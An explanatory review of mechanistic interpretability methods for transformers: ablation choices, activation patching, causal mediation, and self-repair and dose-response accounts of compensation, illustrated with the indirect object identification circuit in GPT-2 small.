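# Ablation, Patching and Decoding: Finding What the Parts of a Transformer Do, in Single Passes and in Iterated Computation

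## What an experiment on a transformer's components measures

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody decides beforehand what any part of it will do. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts do by studying the network's internal computation, and they rely on a few basic experiments. In an ablation, they overwrite a part's activity with a value meant to carry no information about the task. In activation patching, they overwrite it with the same part's activity on a different text. In decoding, they leave the network unchanged and translate one of its intermediate states into words or labels. Each experiment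 yields a number that is easy to overinterpret.

### The forward pass as a sum

A forward pass is one run of the network from text to scores. It begins with an embedding for each token, a vector that stands for the token and its position. The embedding is the first value of a running vector at that position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons. The heads and the MLP read from the stream and add their output back to it. Heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point, and the strength of each match determines how much it copies from that position. The MLP works on each position separately.

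Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_{k-1}$ is the state that the heads of layer $k$ read, and $h'_k$ is the state after they write to it. The attention term is itself a sum over heads. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final state into logits, one raw score per token, which determine the probabilities. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the state before a component reads it. This rescaling matters little for a fixed input, but an intervention that changes the magnitude of the state also changes the scaling factor.

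In this literature, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space. The components' outputs are summed, but each output depends on the state before it, so changing an early one also changes the later ones.

That dependence makes the network a causal graph. Each term is a node, with an arrow to every later term that takes it as input, and the graph has no loops. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) describes how to intervene on this graph. A researcher overwrites the value of a node or an edge and runs the forward pass, which recomputes everything downstream from the altered value. The researcher then compares the new output with the original.

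The addition also lets information bypass any component. If a researcher sets one head's output to zero, the stream loses the vector that head would have added but keeps everything the embedding and earlier layers put there. In a plain chain of layers, where each layer passes on only its own output, deleting a layer would cut off everything before it. A transformer even has a direct path that bypasses all its layers. Elhage and colleagues find that this path helps to supply simple word-pair statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Information in the stream persists unless a later component deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Removing a component therefore measures how much its contribution mattered while everything else was still available, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the component did nothing.

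### Indirect object identification

Much of the literature uses one example, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. The task suits experiments because the answer is a single token and researchers can vary the names, places and objects without changing the sentence's form.

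The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that difference, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John, because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Mary scored above John 99.3% of the time. This is an easier test than ranking the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

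In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference because, apart from layer normalisation, it corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream. Each component's output therefore adds to it or subtracts from it. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the difference by 1, whatever the other components do, whereas its effect on Mary's probability depends on what that probability was before. The measure also cancels out components that raise both names' logits equally, for instance by detecting that a name should come next. However, the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit falls, and an intervention that damages the model may lower the logit of a wrong answer that the model had favoured. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

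Patching requires two forward passes, a clean run on the original prompt and a corrupted run on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. The choice of alteration determines what the experiment can detect. If the second clause begins with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", the answer becomes John, and both the identity and the position of the right name change. If the corrupted prompt also swaps the opening names ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the answer is still John, but John is now in Mary's original position. Patching between this prompt and the original detects components that carry the name itself, but not those that carry only its position. Neither experiment detects components that treat both prompts alike, such as any that register an English sentence about a shop. Wang and colleagues mostly used a reference prompt with three unrelated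 names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition the task depends on.

They traced the behaviour backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven classes. A set of components like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit. The main route through this circuit is as follows.

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before, including where.
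- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last token of the prompt. They attend to the second "John", pick up that signal, and write into the queries of the name movers, which turns those heads' attention away from John.
- **Name mover heads** also act at the last token. They attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.
- **Backup name mover heads** do little of this in an ordinary run, but they take over the copying when a researcher knocks out the name movers, which complicates any measurement by removal.

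The other classes are previous-token heads, induction heads and negative name movers. Previous-token heads and induction heads together detect the repetition in a second way. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues guess that this helps the model avoid overconfident predictions.

### Presence, use and function

An experimenter may want to know whether a piece of information is present in a state, whether the model uses it, or what a component does with it. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

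Researchers usually test whether a property is present in a model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from that state. A successful probe shows that the property is recoverable, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) gives a small example. A network takes three integers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns $i+j+k$. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ without error, but changing that unit's value has no effect on the output.

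*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that early probing work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The experiments removed properties such as part of speech from the model's internal representations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

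Negative results also need careful interpretation. If every probe researchers try fails to find a property, that is good evidence that the property is absent, though a better probe could still find it. Barez and colleagues note that a model may have been using a property even if its behaviour survives the property's removal, because a redundant copy or another pathway can compensate.

Even clear evidence that a model uses a component does not establish what the component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of brain research to a chip that runs old video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped every game, but for some it stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, so it would be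 a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because that game happened to depend on an operation the others could do without.

Wang and colleagues therefore needed more than the drop in logit difference to claim that name movers copy names. They found that the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly its output pointed toward that name's logit. They also used the head's weights alone to compute what it would write if it attended fully to a given name. For each name mover, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence about function because it shows the same operation on names in general. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker, since it rests mainly on where they attend, and Wang and colleagues list checks on those heads' weights that they did not carry out.

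### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is working. A component can have either property without the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted runs replace both words with random ones. Patching corrupted activity into either the head or the neuron during a clean run makes the completion fail, so both are necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's clean activity brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". The neuron is sufficient only in a limited sense,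 because its clean value already contains the result of the whole upstream computation, including the work of the head and both embeddings.

Testing sufficiency in the stricter sense means disabling everything except the components being tested. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the attention heads outside their circuit and found that the logit difference fell by 0.46, which left 87% of the original 3.56. But they left every MLP running, so the experiment showed only that the circuit's heads suffice without the other heads when the rest of the network is in place.

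Whether a component is necessary also depends on which other components are intact. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first. When they removed all the MLPs after the first together, it could no longer do the task at all. Someone who tested only single layers might have concluded that the later MLPs were irrelevant.

### From lesions to causal mediation

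The reasoning behind ablation comes from the study of brain damage. In the 19th century, Broca and Wernicke connected damaged regions to lost abilities. In the 20th, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to explain how researchers infer a function from a dysfunction. Lesions can provide evidence of causes, while brain imaging provides only correlations. But *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that when a lesion of one structure impairs a process, it shows only that damage there is enough to cause the impairment, which may also arise without that damage. Patients may also have had other problems before the lesion. Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial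 on speech recognition.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought a finer method to language-model research from the statistics of treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated the input text as the drug and a neuron or head as the aspirin. They could run the same sentence under every treatment, whereas a clinical trial cannot observe one patient both with and without the drug.

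They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured the indirect effect through a neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving that neuron the value it takes when the prompt has "man". They measured the direct effect by replacing "nurse" with "man" and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

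The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and overwrote the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them at once. The first six heads selected by the search were in layers 4 and 5 of the 12. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, and intervening on all 144 measured only the net result. Still, the experiment showed that a behaviour can depend largely on a small part of a network, which makes it worth searching for circuits.

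Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" for the part of an input change's effect that does not pass through the component, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for the part of the component's own effect on the logits that does not pass through another head. Only a few heads in the final layers, including the name movers, had large direct effects in this second sense. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so a search limited to direct effects on the logits would have missed them.

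## Ablation and the compensation that follows it

Ablating a component means replacing its activity with some value, and it is not obvious which value represents the component's absence. The choice can change the component's measured importance severalfold. Later components also receive the altered state and produce different outputs, which often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and disagree about whether it has one cause or many.

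### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a component outputs 3 on half of a task's prompts and 5 on the other half, and a later component responds to the difference between that output and 4. The difference is normally −1 or 1. Setting the output to zero makes it −4, four times as large as any difference the later component normally receives on these prompts. Setting the output to its average of 4 makes the difference 0. Copying the output from a randomly chosen prompt gives the right value half the time and the wrong one the other half. None of these replacements depends on the current prompt, so they all remove the same information, but they can do very different amounts of damage.

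*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) puts the common ablation methods into one notation, where $A(x)$ is the component's value on prompt $x$ and $X'$ is another prompt drawn at random from the same task.

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What it assumes about "no information" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Zero is a neutral value for this component |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The average is neutral, even if the component never takes that value |
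| Resample | $A(X')$ | A value from an unrelated prompt carries nothing relevant to this one |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered version of $x$ | The altered prompt lacks only what the task needs |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that changes the model's output least | The least disruptive constant is the most neutral one |

Zero is the simplest replacement value for a component's output, but the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state, and it reran its main experiments with mean values instead of zeros as a check. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so aggressive that the final circuit needed more components to maintain its performance. Another old method adds random noise to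 the token embeddings. Like zeroing, it can push the network into states that no real input would produce.

Mean and resample ablation stay closer to ordinary activity, but they remove only what varies across the chosen prompts, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Whatever the prompts share stays in place, as it does when patching between two similar prompts. This helps a researcher isolate the choice between two names, but it makes the result depend on the set of prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses three older objections to mean ablation: it can put the model in an unnatural state, its effect on performance is unpredictable, and it removes variation that later components may rely on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway because it gave much more complete circuits than activation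 patching did.

Counterfactual ablation uses a value that still depends on the prompt, so it may leave useful information behind. Someone must also design a suitable change to the prompt for each task, which is easy for sentences about Mary and John but may be impossible for more general behaviour.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can make the model respond as if to a different prompt, or contradict what the other components carry. A measure of importance should capture only deletion. They therefore search for the constant

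$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. There is no exact formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Because the comparison is with the model's own output and not with the correct answer, a component that causes errors also counts as important.

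No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is the constant with the lowest expected loss. Resampling picks a different constant each time, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Since all these methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

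They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Zeroing made this median component look about nine times as important as the best constant did. The ranking of the components also changed with the method. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable comparison because it avoids many contradictory signals, but it is not a ground truth.

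The constant used in optimal ablation can encode anything common to all the task's prompts, and a different task needs a different constant. A small loss means only that a fixed value can replace the component on this task.

The choice of ablation method also affects how faithful a whole circuit appears. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with means over their three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit looks less faithful under resampling than under mean ablation. They also found that some combinations of method and circuit score above 100%, meaning the ablated model prefers the right answer by more than the intact model does, or below 0%, meaning it prefers the wrong answer. They conclude that faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

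### Removing one direction

Researchers can also ablate a single direction in activation space. If $h$ is a state and $d$ is a vector of length 1, the usual way to remove the direction is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

The product $h\cdot d$ measures how far the state extends along $d$, and the formula subtracts that component. With $h=(2,1)$ and $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the product is 2 and the new state is $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $d$. The component perpendicular to $d$ is unchanged.

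This zero-ablates a single coordinate, so it makes the same assumption about zero. If the coordinate is 3 on some prompts and 5 on others, setting it to 0 inserts a value far from both. A mean version adds back $\bar{c}\,d$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $h\cdot d$ over the task's prompts. Ablating a single coordinate also assumes that the information lies along one line.

Removing a direction $d$ from the residual stream erases what all earlier components wrote along it, whereas switching off one neuron that writes along $d$ removes only that neuron's share. Later layers can write along $d$ again, so keeping the direction out requires repeating the subtraction after each of them. The subtraction also shortens the vector, in this example from a length of 2.24 to 1. Normalisation then enlarges what is left, and this enlargement can look like compensation.

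### Self-repair

If nothing downstream reacted to an ablation, the correct token's logit would fall by exactly the direct effect (DE) that the ablation removed, the part that reaches the logit without passing through a later component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

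For example, if a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, the change is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The best-known case involves the name mover heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at their ordinary outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined, so ablating one group at a time would underestimate both.

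McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a larger model on a different task. They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, taking replacement values from 15 other prompts because the results varied a lot between replacements. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top token's logit with the total effect of ablating it.

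McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, for two reasons. First, a later attention layer can contribute more after an ablation, as layer 20 did when they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Second, some late MLP layers lower the top token's logit in an ordinary run, which the researchers call erasure, and these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

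At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated attention layer accounted for 92% of the variance in downstream compensation across prompts. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

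### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a researcher ablates one head on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the correct next token's logit over a million tokens. They repeated the experiment in other models. They often analyzed a head only on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

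Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was seldom complete, and the amount varied widely between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the later changes more than made up for the loss, so the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation. They identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

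The first is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. An ablation tends to shorten the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else reacts, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

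Suppose the logit is 15, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and the scaling ratio is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling ratio was above 1 on 90.7% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many heads and layers. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

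The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons at a time. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect by itself. The neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

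They also proposed a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the current state is a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy the name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. They found support for this in backup name movers, which start to copy names when they receive the state that the name movers normally read. But heads with basic functions, such as the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

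### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single mechanism. In their account, some later components, which they call counterweights, already oppose an earlier component in every ordinary run, before any ablation. When the earlier component's signal weakens, the opposition weakens in proportion, and an experimenter sees this as compensation. The idea extends anti-erasure to components that earlier work had described as backups.

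A single ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two conditions. A component that responds in proportion could show the same rise as one that switches on when the signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's effect on the verdict.

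Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activity on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activity on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is $m=(a(x)+a(x'))/2$ and their contrast is $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$. If a researcher fixes the neuron at a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it does not distinguish them, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the partner prompt.

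If a neuron has activity 2 on the prompt and −1 on its partner, the midpoint is 0.5 and the contrast is −3. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2(0.5-0)/(-3)=-0.33$, which overshoots the neutral point and inserts a weak signal for the opposite verdict. If the neuron's mean over the whole dataset is 1.2, mean ablation gives $2(0.5-1.2)/(-3)=0.47$, so nearly half of the original signal remains. Neither ablation removes the signal exactly. On the partner prompt both signs flip, so zero ablation gives 0.33 and mean ablation gives −0.47.

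To see how later directions respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose on both prompts. They then replaced a later direction's activity with its activity on the partner prompt and recorded how much support for the correct verdict was lost. This loss is the direction's contribution $E$. Between doses of −1 and 1 it closely followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

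The term "own" is the contribution at the neutral dose, and $\gamma$ measures how the contribution depends on the core. Counterweights have a negative $\gamma$. Directions with a positive $\gamma$, which Ahmad and colleagues call relays, pass on the core's signal. The researchers fitted separate "own" terms for true and false statements. With a single term for both, the line predicted poorly in Mistral.

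A counterweight with own = 0 and $\gamma=-0.5$ contributes −0.5 in an ordinary run. Under the zero ablation in the example, the line gives a contribution of 0.17, a rise of 0.67. Under the mean ablation it gives −0.23, a rise of 0.27. The same component, with the same wiring, therefore appears to compensate two and a half times as strongly under zero ablation as under mean ablation. The order reverses on the partner prompt. Ahmad and colleagues think this explains much of the noise in earlier studies, where the data determined a different dose for every prompt. In their own data, mean ablation sometimes gave doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements tends to give a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which kind the replacement came from.

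Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The size of $\gamma$ correlated with how well the core's output weights matched the later direction's input weights (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that $\gamma$ reflects the trained network and is not just a product of the intervention.

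Ahmad and colleagues then tested the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers. Head 7 in layer 10, a copy-suppression head that lowers the score of a token the model is already predicting, was by far the strongest, with $\gamma=-0.886$. Of the three heads that did not follow the law, two hardly responded and the third had a curved response. The curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 7 in layer 10, through which the third head receives much of the signal.

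The claim that every ablation is a dose goes further than the evidence, which comes mainly from one task. The 81 directions come from a list by Ahmad and colleagues of directions whose most strongly promoted or suppressed tokens include words for truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different among other directions. The law also covers only doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and for one of the two name movers, mean ablation fell outside the range on 40% of the prompt pairs. Within the range, the test at 0.5 and −0.5 shows that the response is smooth, but it could still curve gently.

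Their intervention also differs from an ordinary ablation. They gave both prompts in a pair the same dose, while ablating to a constant gives them opposite doses, as in the worked example. They used recorded activity to calculate where ordinary ablations fall, and the fitted lines apply there only if the linear model is right.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads differently, as dormant parts that become active when the primary heads fail. Measuring each head in the intact model could not distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head, so they measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the name movers were removed. Given a known backup and another candidate head, both picked at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing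 other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the same backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing. Rescaling was not the main cause either, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed.

As a group, the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew step by step as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. A response that was always active would grow in the same way, so these results don't show that the backups were dormant. Another account treats backup behaviour as an interaction effect, in which a head's measured effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

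The dose account has not fully explained the backups either. According to the slopes Ahmad and colleagues report, moving the name movers from their ordinary dose to the neutral one raises the contributions of the five backups that fit the law by about 0.3 logits in total. Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11 across eight backups after removing three name movers. The two studies measure contributions differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference could plausibly be real. At the neutral dose the name movers still write a mixture of both names, whereas after an ablation that sets them to zero they write nothing. A backup that responds to the absence of any name would therefore respond only to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that switch on only under ablation.

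There is independent evidence that components oppose one another in ordinary runs, when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. All four models in the true-or-false experiments come from makers of these families. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain self-repair.

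Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the compensation comes from relaxed opposition. They ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the answer name, and the logit difference fell by 0.97 less than the direct contribution removed. Copy-suppression heads, which had subtracted 0.41 in the ordinary run, subtracted 0.32 less after the ablation, which explains about a third of the compensation. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 more, and normalisation accounted for most of the small remainder. The 0.51 could include both further counterweights and genuine backups.

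In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. The backup heads' contribution then hardly increased, although it had increased after a full ablation. This suggests that the backup heads respond mainly to changes in other components, not directly to the retrieval heads' missing output.

The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored about 0.12. The larger model's copy-suppression heads subtracted only about 0.2 logits in the ordinary run, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model, so reducing their suppression could restore less. Some backup heads still mattered in Pythia-12B, where holding them at their ordinary outputs increased the damage by about 0.3 logits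 in a separate test with a larger ablation.

For induction heads, the relation with size may be reversed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. This removed up to 63.7% of a model's gain on repeated text, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The small losses in the larger models appear to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads are not repaired, but other heads in those models may already have been doing the same work, in which case the gain would survive without any of them changing what they do.

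## Activation patching and interaction effects

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activity in one run with its activity from a run on a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. If the replacement changes the answer, the component carries some information about that difference. Researchers can patch in either direction, and the two directions often produce very different rankings of the same components. The rankings differ because of interaction effects, meaning that a component's contribution depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

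### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual activation patching procedure as three forward passes. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt might be "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activity of every component of interest.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output, which should now favour "Rome".
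3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activity with its saved clean value, and let the model compute everything downstream as usual.

If the third run favours "Paris", the component's clean activity was enough to restore the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each component, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 forward passes per pair of prompts.

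This version is called denoising because it puts clean activity into a corrupted run. It tests whether the clean activity is sufficient to produce "Paris". In noising, the researcher puts saved corrupted activity into a clean run and checks whether "Paris" is lost, which tests whether the clean activity it replaced is necessary.

Corruption does more damage on some prompts than on others, so researchers usually divide the effect of a patch by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For denoising, with the logit difference as the measure, this gives

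$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean result. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the score is 3.5/7, or 0.5. For noising, the numerator is the clean value minus the patched value. Components that work against the right answer can score below 0. The score becomes unstable when the corruption hardly changes the output, because the denominator is close to zero.

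A patch can replace a single head's output or the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole states, then moving to smaller components. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched whole states in both directions to study how four language models read code with misleading comments or names. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each, one with a changed comment or name and one with changed code. Every change kept the number of tokens the same, so each position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other. When the models predicted a function's output, the states that shifted the answer were at the changed words in the early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in the middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in the later layers.

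### Choosing the corrupted run

As in the Mary and John example, the corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find components that process the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find those that detect its language.

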